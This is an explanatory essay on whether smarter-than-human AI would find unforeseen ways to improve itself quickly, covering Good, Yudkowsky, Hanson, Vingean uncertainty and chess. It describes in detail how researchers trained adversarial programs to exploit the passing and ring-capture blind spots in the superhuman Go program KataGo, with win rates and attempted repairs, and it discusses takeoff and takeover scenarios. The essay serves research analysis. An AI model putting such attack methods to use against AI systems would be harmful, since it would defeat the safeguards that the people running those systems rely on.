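# Unforeseeable capabilities of smarter minds as an argument for sudden gains in AI

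## The claim and the debate it comes from

The argument from unforeseeable capabilities belongs to the debate over how quickly artificial intelligence could improve once AI systems do the work of improving it. Proponents argue that a system smarter than any human will find ways to become more capable that nobody foresaw, so forecasts based on the known ways will be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in 2008 under the name "magic". Critics answer that people can use it to defend any prediction. The dispute is about the speed and suddenness of AI progress, not about whether a very capable system would be safe.

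Here, "unforeseen method" means a way of gaining capability that human forecasters did not list in advance. The two sides disagree about how many good unforeseen methods exist and how quickly a smarter system would find them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The debate goes back to a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

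Later writers distinguish recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement is the general process in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better. An intelligence explosion is a run of that process fast enough to leave human ability far behind, and the process can easily fall short of it. Yudkowsky's 2008 example of falling short is a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions and tries to make them run faster. Programmers can run a compiler on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more speedups. The next pass adds a fifth of 20%, or 4 points, the pass after that adds 0.8, and the total levels off at 25%.

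*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a number from nuclear physics, k, to describe the difference between a fizzle and an explosion. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached a k of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. At a k of 0.9994 the count would have levelled off. For AI, one can read k as the number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.5, a hundred improvements lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and the total approaches two hundred. At 0.9 the total approaches a thousand. At 1 or above it keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms do not think. The pile only shows how a small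 change in one quantity can lead to a very different outcome.

Nobody has measured k for AI design, and informed people have guessed differently. On the pessimistic view, which Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work, so an AI that does work w gains only log(w). Feeding the gain back in barely helps. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915 after one round, then stays at 6.915 to three decimal places. On the middle view, k is just above 1, as it seems to be in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. Good's picture requires k to be well above 1.

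Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer for lay readers, describes a slow takeoff in which AIs match the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, and reach an IQ of 340 in 2190, which leaves people decades to work beside them as equals. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a range of "months or years, or days or seconds" for the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence.

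### Extending a curve and adding up causes

Trend extrapolation means extending a measured curve, whatever caused it. For example, Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. If the doubling time is eighteen months, a forecaster can predict four times as many transistors in three years without knowing how engineers will achieve it. Mechanism extrapolation means combining the effects of specific improvements the forecaster can identify. A forecaster who knows that a new printing process will double the count and a better layout will multiply it by 1.5 predicts three times as many transistors.

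A curve of past chip progress already includes the effects of tricks that nobody foresaw at the time. A list of named improvements includes only those its maker thought of, so it always omits unforeseen methods. Such methods change the trend only if they start to arrive faster, or to matter more, than they used to.

Yudkowsky tells a story from 2001 in which the two methods conflict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a chart that extended Moore's Law at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether the old pace could still hold once such minds existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. If the engineers themselves ran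 on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so by this formula computing speed would reach infinity at 36 months. He does not believe that number, but he thinks it points in the right direction, and that a trend produced by human engineers cannot be used to predict what happens after the engineers change.

That calculation still rests on a cause everybody can name. The argument from magic is about the causes nobody can.

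### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the five sources of discontinuity

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter on blogs with the economist Robin Hanson. They later collected the posts in a book, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

Hanson's starting point was that past growth is the best guide to future growth. Over the very long run, he saw steady growth rates with a few rare jumps to faster ones: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Judging by the spacing, he thought another jump could well come within a century. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. Hanson therefore also expected rapid change, but he objected to how Yudkowsky reached his prediction. He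 wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, and that people should check them on familiar cases before applying them to something as remote as superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky's 2013 reply borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s policymakers relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once they began to exploit it, because workers and employers changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that a regularity can fail when the behaviour underneath it changes. Yudkowsky argued that economic growth is such a regularity, because it rests on human brains that have stayed much the same throughout recorded history. He also complained that everyone who appeals to the past picks a different part of it, with Kurzweil choosing Moore's Law and Hanson choosing farming and industry.

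Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect discontinuity, meaning a jump in some quantity well above its earlier trend. He covered three in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* on 24 November 2008 and the other two the next day.

- A cascade happens when one improvement opens the way to a different one, as farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and the records to writing.
- A cycle feeds the output of a repeatable process back into its input, as in Fermi's pile, where one more layer of uranium could turn a reaction that dies down into one that climbs.
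- An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did.
- Recursion is improvement that reaches the improver itself, which a computer mouse hardly does, and which Eurisko, a program of the 1980s that revised its own rules, did without taking off.

Magic is the fifth.

A reader named Tyrrell quickly objected to the list in the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, writing that Yudkowsky had mistaken his own role in the Fermi story. Fermi had a model and made a precise prediction from it, which Tyrrell thought was closer to what Hanson was doing. Yudkowsky was more like a bystander warning Fermi that something unexpected might upset his calculations. Tyrrell thought such warnings were sound in general but did not show where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. Another reader replied that Hanson's model was also unlike Fermi's calculation,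 since it was only a rough line through a few historical events. Both comments seem fair, and Tyrrell's applies most strongly to magic, since that item on the list consists almost entirely of a warning about the unexpected.

### The "magic" passage

Yudkowsky first sets the supernatural aside, then asks what Victorians would have said about the future. He thinks most would have talked of flying machines and enormous engines, and a very few visionaries might have suggested space travel or computers like those Charles Babbage designed. Nobody, he thinks, would have suggested nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. The Victorians in this example get some things right by extending what they know, but they miss a whole category because nothing they know suggests it.

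He adds that later generations have also done things earlier ones thought impossible. If people in 1900 had tried to set limits on what human civilization could do in a billion years, it would have passed some of those limits within the century. He gives the example of turning lead into gold.

The surprises so far separate humans from other humans, but Yudkowsky also writes of the kind of magic that a gun is to a wolf, or that human genetic engineering is to natural selection. A good course of lectures could have taught a Victorian what nanotechnology is, but no lectures could explain a gun to a wolf. Natural selection can't be surprised, so the comparison with it must be about what a search can reach. Yudkowsky's later paper gives a sense of the scale. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs some 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design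 a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day.

Yudkowsky then turns to AI. Becoming more capable helps with almost any aim, so a smart system has reason to work at it. He says he should expect to be surprised if a mind smarter than his own is doing this, because it will be looking for "shorter shortcuts" than he can see and may be able to imagine much larger jumps than he can.

He concludes that someone who builds a mind smarter than themselves, and then watches it improve faster than they thought possible, has no right to complain. Human history alone should have led them to expect "a significant probability of being surprised". He means the kind of surprise that nanotechnology would have been to a Victorian, not nanotechnology that turns out 50% faster than planned.

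Yudkowsky claims in this passage that there is some probability of surprise, but he doesn't predict a particular speed. A forecaster who thinks takeoff will most likely last ten years can grant a one-in-five chance that some unforeseen method cuts it to one year and still give ten years as her best guess. She should worry more about a short takeoff and prepare for it, which may matter a good deal in practice. But the passage doesn't oblige her to forecast a fast takeoff, and it doesn't prove that one will happen.

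Yudkowsky also says little about suddenness in the passage. Magic comes last on his list of reasons to expect discontinuity, a list he called "somewhat ad-hoc", and most of his case for it is about how far the future can exceed what people imagined beforehand. That doesn't require sudden change, since nanotechnology would have astonished a Victorian even if it had arrived gradually.

### The argument in five premises

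Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics broke the argument into numbered steps. The reconstruction below is an attempt to do so, and its wording is not his.

1. A smarter system searches more of the possible ways to gain capability, searches them better, and applies what it finds to itself.
2. Much better ways exist than the ones people know.
3. People cannot list those ways in advance.
4. So forecasts built from known mechanisms come out too low.
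5. The gains that such forecasts miss arrive suddenly.

The steps of this argument need quite different kinds of support. The claim that a smarter system searches better is close to true by definition, though how much better is uncertain. The claim that much better methods exist is about the world, and it may be false for any given problem, because people may already have found a method close to the best possible. The room for improvement, meaning the gap between the best known method and the best possible one, limits what any amount of intelligence can gain. The claim that people cannot list the methods is about forecasters, and it can be partly true, since they may foresee some methods, or foresee their effects without the details.

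Unforeseeable capabilities do not by themselves make forecasts too low. A forecaster may add an allowance for what she cannot list, or rely on a trend that already includes past surprises. For a forecast to be too low, the things it leaves out must also help more than they hurt. A Victorian would have been surprised by some of the limits that physicists have since discovered, as well as by the inventions.

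Finally, even if smarter minds have capabilities that we can't foresee, gains in AI need not be sudden. Suppose forecasters expect AI capability to double every year, by some agreed measure, but unforeseen methods make it triple every year instead. After five years, capability will have grown by a factor of 243, not the 32 they predicted. Their forecast will have been badly wrong even though capability grew at a steady rate.

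### The restatement of 2013

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in "Returns on Unknown Unknowns", a short section of the 2013 paper. He used the example of the Victorians again and added the thousand years between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries, as well as chimpanzees, who cannot understand humans although the two brains have much the same design.

He extends the claim that better methods exist to physics itself, since people may not know all the laws that matter. But he cautions that the possibility of some error in today's physics doesn't make any particular error likely. New physics can also rule things out, as it did when physicists discovered the speed-of-light limit, which was unknown in the nineteenth century. And some kinds of magic would have left traces. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why nobody from another star has turned up,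 and if people could travel back in time without restriction, the present would be full of visitors.

The main addition is an argument for why ignorance leads to forecasts that are too low. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that a smarter mind looking for shortcuts may find larger jumps than he can imagine, but he had not discussed unknowns that turn out to be bad news. He now addresses them by arguing that a rational agent chooses among the possibilities it discovers. The world may contain terrible investments that nobody has thought of, such as a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, but a superintelligence will avoid them.

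Suppose there are ten untried changes to an AI system, each as likely to make it 10% better as 10% worse. A forecaster who averages over them expects no gain. A system that can test each change and keep only the ones that work has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. On average it finds five, and five gains of 10% compound to 61%. This advantage depends on testing, so it shrinks if trials are slow or expensive, or if a bad change looks good until much later. In the worst case, the system does no better than the forecaster's average.

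Yudkowsky also argued in the same paper that Hanson's estimates would be "predictably biased way down" because they stuck to well-observed curves. This charge is mostly distinct from the argument from magic, because both men could name the factors he accused Hanson of omitting, which were faster, larger and better-designed brains. Hanson had modelled a future economy of software copies of human minds, in which growth comes from having more of them. He replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but still held that the result was biased in one direction. A forecaster can correct this kind of bias by adding the missing factors to the model, but can't add methods that nobody has thought of.

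The 2013 version makes a more modest claim about suddenness than the 2008 list. Yudkowsky says that an intelligence explosion might go faster than he expects, but he denies that anyone should be certain that a being slightly smarter than a human would take over the universe in five seconds. He admits that he does not know what probability the lesser "impossibilities" deserve. His argument also relies less on magic. In a footnote, he explains that he leaves unknown unknowns to the end because the case for a fast takeoff should stand without them. He adds that they change little in his own view because he already believed what they imply. He also anticipates that a reader will call the whole thesis undefeatable because of this one part.

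### The 2025 book

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers on the dangers of superhuman AI. Its website has supplements for each chapter, and those for chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, contain the fullest later version of the claims about undiscovered methods.

In the supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years, but would not have been "totally helpless". People have described inventions decades ahead when they could reason about them technically. Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Turing and Alonzo Church worked out much of the theory of computers before anyone could build a good one. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that every book ever written would fit, as data,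 in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, and he knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores information at about that density. Nobody has built such a cube yet, though a memory card now packs 17.6 trillion bits into a sliver 0.6 millimetres across.

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another of the supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares now write that it is difficult to predict the exact technology a superintelligence would use, but easier to predict that the technology would run close to physical limits. The Victorian in the 2008 example could not have predicted either.

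This makes the claim that much better methods exist more important, and the nanotechnology supplement argues for it at length. Evolution builds through small changes that must each be useful immediately, which puts many good designs out of its reach. The freely rotating wheel is about as simple as a machine can be, but it seems to have evolved only three times, always at the molecular scale. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or a similar crystal, and calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody has made one, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the exact design would fail somewhere, but they take it as a measure of how far biology is from the limit of what is possible.

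This is strong evidence of unused possibilities in engineering. It bears less directly on the speed of AI progress, because a better blood cell does not make anybody smarter. For that, the unused possibilities would have to be in computers or learning algorithms, and no one has a calculation like Feynman's for algorithms. The supplement is mainly about how a superintelligence, once it exists, might overpower people. On how a superintelligence would come about, Yudkowsky and Soares say that technological change can go much faster when AIs do the science, and that such a system might well find faster techniques than any they describe. The second point is the claim from 2008.

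*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* addresses a weak spot in the 2013 argument, the need for trials. It lists ways a fast thinker could get round slow tests. The thinker could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable ones side by side. It could also combine several experiments into one and untangle the messy results by thinking, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. This is mechanism extrapolation that names every route in advance, so a sceptic can ask how much time each would save.

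The argument for suddenness changes most. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer their own question with "Probably", now citing a threshold effect rather than the shortcuts of a mind beyond human imagination. At a threshold, a little more of the same ingredient has a much larger result, as one more layer of uranium did for Fermi. Their main evidence is that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with much the same parts, and that only humans have gone to the moon. On this account, people cannot foresee where the threshold lies. This is a narrower kind of ignorance than the Victorian's, and AI developers could still be a long way from any threshold.

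Yudkowsky and Soares call a very rapid takeoff "decently likely" but say that their case against building superintelligence does not depend on it. Their case requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people. A possible threshold matters to them because anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left.

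## Predicting a smarter player's result without predicting its moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge planned a sequel to his early story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told this anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. It now opens *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI. In "Bookworm, Run!" Vinge had simply extrapolated technology, and this led him to a point where he could extrapolate no further. He expected history to reach the same point once people created minds greater than their own, and he thought they would then need new models.

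Campbell had in mind the practical difficulty that an author has to think of everything a character says, even when the character is meant to be cleverer than the author. Authors can get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, or by choosing the solution first and building the puzzle around it. They can also leave out the brilliant speech and write that it won the room over. This works because readers can believe in the result without hearing the words. Similarly, much of what people can say in advance about a smarter mind concerns the results it will get rather than how it will get them.

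### What the chess argument proves

Campbell's complaint becomes a claim about forecasting if we replace the author with a chess player. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a 1997 match. Suppose a club player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. She could then play exactly as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. Since she doesn't play that well, she can't predict all its moves.

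Vinge's principle says that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be as smart. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. So Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves to make it play chess better than they could.

The proof shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move a stronger player makes. A decent player can still guess most of them, because many are obvious, such as recapturing after losing a queen. Suppose the club player guesses right 95% of the time. Her chance of guessing all forty moves of a game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average she misses two, and those may be the moves that beat her.

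A reader of the Arbital page raised a different objection, that anyone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without sleep would need more than six years to match one second of its search. The reader knew this was not feasible and wondered whether the point was merely philosophical. The objection does show that the principle needs a condition, and the Arbital page includes one by referring to predicting the moves "without machine aid". The condition matters a good deal for AI, because the sure way to learn what a smarter system will come up with is to run it, which is no longer forecasting.

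This directly implies one version of the claim that people cannot list in advance the ways a smarter system would gain capability. A person who could write out every improvement the system will find, in enough detail to carry it out, would already have found them all herself.

We can still list options that a smarter mind might choose. White has exactly 20 legal first moves in chess, so a child who knows the rules can list every opening move Deep Blue might make, but can't choose among them well. In the same way, a forecaster can write down "a better training algorithm" or "a chip that wastes less energy" without being able to supply either. Vinge's principle implies only that nobody can fill in all the details, not that the gains will come from a direction nobody has thought of. The chess comparison probably makes the forecaster's job look too easy, because engineering has no rulebook that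 sets out the legal moves.

### Knowing the end without the middle

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while fairly sure of their result. As a chess program improves, its programmers become less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win. The idea contradicts a view that people sometimes attribute to Yudkowsky, that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

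Yudkowsky worried that confidence in a stronger player's win, without knowing its moves, might only disguise ignorance. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He would predict either man's next move by guessing whatever looked best to him, so his forecasts for both would be identical. His beliefs about them differ only in how he expects the game to end. He expects Kasparov to win, and that prediction would be wrong if Mr. G won or drew, even though it doesn't specify any moves.

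He also gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict which way the car will go, but he was sure before he got in that it would reach the airport. To be sure of that, he needed to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route, and knew the city. He didn't need to know where the drive started.

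We can predict some of a smarter agent's results without fully knowing its goal. In an example on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can tell that its builders wanted to move energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for, because doing so is useful for many purposes. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in his 2008 passage on magic when he assumed that a smart system would try to become more capable, whatever else it wanted.

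### The random Kasparov

A month before he wrote that passage, Yudkowsky published a thought experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008) that separates the two kinds of prediction. Before each of Kasparov's turns, Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each legal move Kasparov could make. A computer then picks a move at random according to those probabilities, so it plays a move he gives 30% three times in ten.

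In any given position, he would now give the same odds for the computer's move as for Kasparov's. But he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer, because the computer will eventually make a terrible move that Kasparov would never have considered.

This can happen even when the odds are well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance are played a tenth of the time. A forecaster who knows only the rules of chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of the 20 legal opening moves a 5% chance, since exactly one of them will be played.

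A puzzle remains, because the odds on moves determine the odds on games. The chance of a complete game is the chance of its first move, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The opponent's chance of winning is the sum of the chances of all the games it wins. Two opponents with the same odds on moves in every position should therefore have the same chance of winning.

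A forecaster with unlimited computing power would do this sum, find that he had contradicted himself, and change his odds. Yudkowsky can't do the sum because there are far too many possible games. His belief that Kasparov will win comes from Kasparov's reputation and results, while his odds on the moves come from his own weak grasp of the board, so the two can remain inconsistent. The Arbital term for the ability he lacks is logical omniscience, which means seeing at once everything that follows from what one already knows.

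Suppose a game lasts forty turns, and on each turn the amateur's opponent must choose between a sound move and a losing one. The amateur can't tell which is which, so he gives each a 50% chance. Kasparov can always tell, and the computer flips a coin. The amateur's forecast of any single move is equally good for both opponents, but Kasparov will make forty sound moves in a row, while the computer has about one chance in a trillion of doing so. The amateur is unsure of Kasparov's next move only because he doesn't know which move is sound. He does know that Kasparov will choose the sound one, but the coin flip doesn't depend on which move is sound.

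This also explains why the same surprising move is bad news from Kasparov and good news from the computer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the amateur sees a sensible move and a strange sacrifice, and thinks the sacrifice has a 10% chance of being brilliant and a 90% chance of being a blunder. Kasparov will play it only if it is brilliant, so the amateur gives a 10% probability to Kasparov playing it. The computer copies that probability, so it plays the sacrifice one time in ten whether or not it is good.

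Suppose the amateur thinks each opponent has a 10% chance of playing the sacrifice and will otherwise play the sensible move. Against Kasparov, he expects to lose 90% of the time after the sensible move and 99% after a brilliant sacrifice, or 90.9% overall. When Kasparov plays the sacrifice, the amateur's chance of losing rises to 99%. Against the computer, which will play badly later on, he expects to lose 30% of the time after the sensible move, 70% after a brilliant sacrifice and 5% after a blundered one, or about 28% overall. When the computer plays the sacrifice, he still thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a blunder, so his chance of losing falls to 11.5%.

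The inference about Kasparov works because a strong player picks the move he rates above all others, including the one the amateur thought best. A surprising move is therefore probably better than it looks, as commentators discovered with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016. But the amateur can infer this only because he knows how strong his opponent is. An odd move from a player of unknown strength might be a shortcut or a mistake, and people who see an AI system do something odd often don't know how capable it is.

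### A floor, and the distance above it

The chess argument carries over best to self-improvement as a lower bound on results. Suppose a system can do everything people can do, and people have a plan for making AI better. The system can carry out that plan too, and will do something else only if it rates the alternative higher, as Kasparov did with the sacrifice. The system's results should therefore be at least as good as those of the best plan people know, even if no one can predict what it will do instead. This seems to be the soundest part of the argument from unforeseen methods.

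This floor holds only if the system knows the plan, has the same money, chips and time to carry it out, aims at the same quantity the forecaster is measuring, and judges plans at least as well as people do. The floor is set by what the plan would actually deliver, which may be less than the planners hope. If a forecast adds up five named improvements and two of them turn out not to work, the forecast was above the floor.

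The chess argument gives reason to expect a smarter system to do at least as well as the best human plan, but it doesn't show how much better the system would do. Suppose the best human plan would double the efficiency of AI software in a year. A smarter system might multiply it by 2.1 or by 200. Either result fits the argument and might come from methods nobody foresaw, but only the 200-fold gain would be an intelligence explosion. A chess win counts the same whether it is narrow or overwhelming, so we can't infer the size of the gain from our confidence that Kasparov will win.

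In Go, a large enough head start can outweigh a large difference in skill. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's groups by enclosing them, and a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) states that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The best Go programs are much stronger than any professional, so how much a better mind can achieve depends on its starting position as well as its ability.

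Chess results are also predictable for reasons that don't apply to the speed of self-improvement. The rules define winning, and both players want to win. No rule defines "more capable", and a system told to make a chatbot cheaper might find ingenious ways to do that but do little to speed up AI research.

A chess player only has to be better than Mr. G to win, but a researcher has to solve the problem itself. If two chemists look for a compound that can't exist, both will fail, even if one of them is a genius.

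Chess also has a long record of results. Players' ratings come from their past games, and under the usual formula a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. A forecaster can use those figures to judge how much confidence a given lead deserves. Nobody can work out equivalent figures for a system that improves itself, because there is no record of past takeoffs.

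Without those features, a forecaster who accepts all of Yudkowsky's argument about Kasparov can say that a smarter system would probably improve AI at least as fast as people would with the same resources. To say that it would improve AI very fast, she needs evidence about the problems it would have to solve, because the chess argument is only about the players.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a bad player

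Even the modest forecast relies on the rule that the stronger player wins. In Go that rule failed badly.

KataGo is a free Go program that was the strongest publicly available when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. It learned by playing against itself, which one might expect to remove weaknesses, since it can discover any trick that works against it.

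Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions of KataGo, and then to versions that searched more.

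The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, ending the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could not change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

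The researchers then ran the attack again on the repaired program. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only slowly. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture.

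This adversary is a bad Go player. In the game records the researchers published as *Human games*, Tony Wang, a Go novice on the team, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, and he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nobody could have predicted all these results from a single ranking of strength.

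People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even when he gave the bot those nine extra stones. He won 14 of 15 games in a match that the Financial Times reported, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

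KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and the adversary recovered much of its strength.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly in a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which its developer had kept extending. The second was nine rounds of training in which a new attacker trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer suspected that the convolutional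 design was why it misjudged large groups.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any practice on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
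| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In each of these studies the defenders could easily beat any attack that stayed the same, but they could not stop a freshly trained attacker, which usually used another version of the ring. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker, which used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program from the arms race, beat that program 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096.

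This is a reason to be cautious about a more hopeful result. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games of the original adversary, so it is unclear how their program would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

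These defeats undermine the floor more than they undermine Vinge's principle, because the floor assumes a system that can do everything people can do. KataGo is far better than people at Go overall, yet it can't notice that a ring of stones is in danger, which a novice does easily after a short explanation. A system might likewise outperform human researchers on most of their work and still fail at one step of a plan that they could have carried out. People working alongside it could catch the mistake, though they would slow it down.

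The rule that a strong player's surprising move is probably a good one can fail in the same way. One of the attackers Tseng and colleagues trained beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. An onlooker who knew that KataGo was superhuman, and reasoned as the amateur did about Kasparov, would have mistaken this for a brilliant sacrifice.

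Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that KataGo was a fixed program facing an opponent built to exploit it. A human who lost to the ring trick would soon learn to avoid it, and a system that improves itself should be able to learn from its losses too. Research problems, unlike that opponent, are not trained for months to find an investigator's blind spots. On this view, the Go results are a warning about security more than about the pace of research. That seems mostly right, but it means granting that a result can't be predicted from "smarter" alone, without knowing what the obstacle is and whether the system can notice that it is failing.

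The Go attack also complicates the premise that smarter systems are the ones that find unforeseen methods. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who used it had exploited the ring. A program that loses to novices found it through long trial and error, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The program needed many games and a fast, clear signal of success, but it didn't need to understand Go better than KataGo. A human expert could then learn the trick by studying the games.

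## Solutions people could not recognise, and limits no mind can pass

A forecaster can be sure that a stronger player will win without knowing by how much. When the task is to solve a problem rather than beat an opponent, the margin depends on how much better the best possible solution is than the one people already use. Some problems leave a lot of room for improvement, while others provably leave almost none. Yudkowsky and the other writers on Arbital also made the bolder claim that people might not recognise a good new solution even with the plans in front of them.

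### Surprises people accept and surprises they would reject

The physicist Mario Krenn used a program called MELVIN to design experiments in quantum mechanics. It produced set-ups that he and his colleagues had not thought of, and it could take them days or weeks to understand why one worked. Krenn told Scientific American that once they understood a solution, they could generalise it immediately. Other teams have since carried out some of the experiments.

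Arbital calls an agent that finds options people did not think of "cognitively uncontainable", because nobody can hold all of its options in mind. Vinge's principle supports roughly this much. Strong cognitive uncontainability is the further claim that the agent has solutions an observer would not recognise as solutions even when shown them.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the standard example of a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. He could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, even if he hadn't thought of it himself. But he wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a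 motor, has no reason to think the machine would work.

The example assumes that nobody explains the missing facts to him and nobody switches the machine on. If someone did either, he would soon change his mind, so the claim is about what people can judge in advance.

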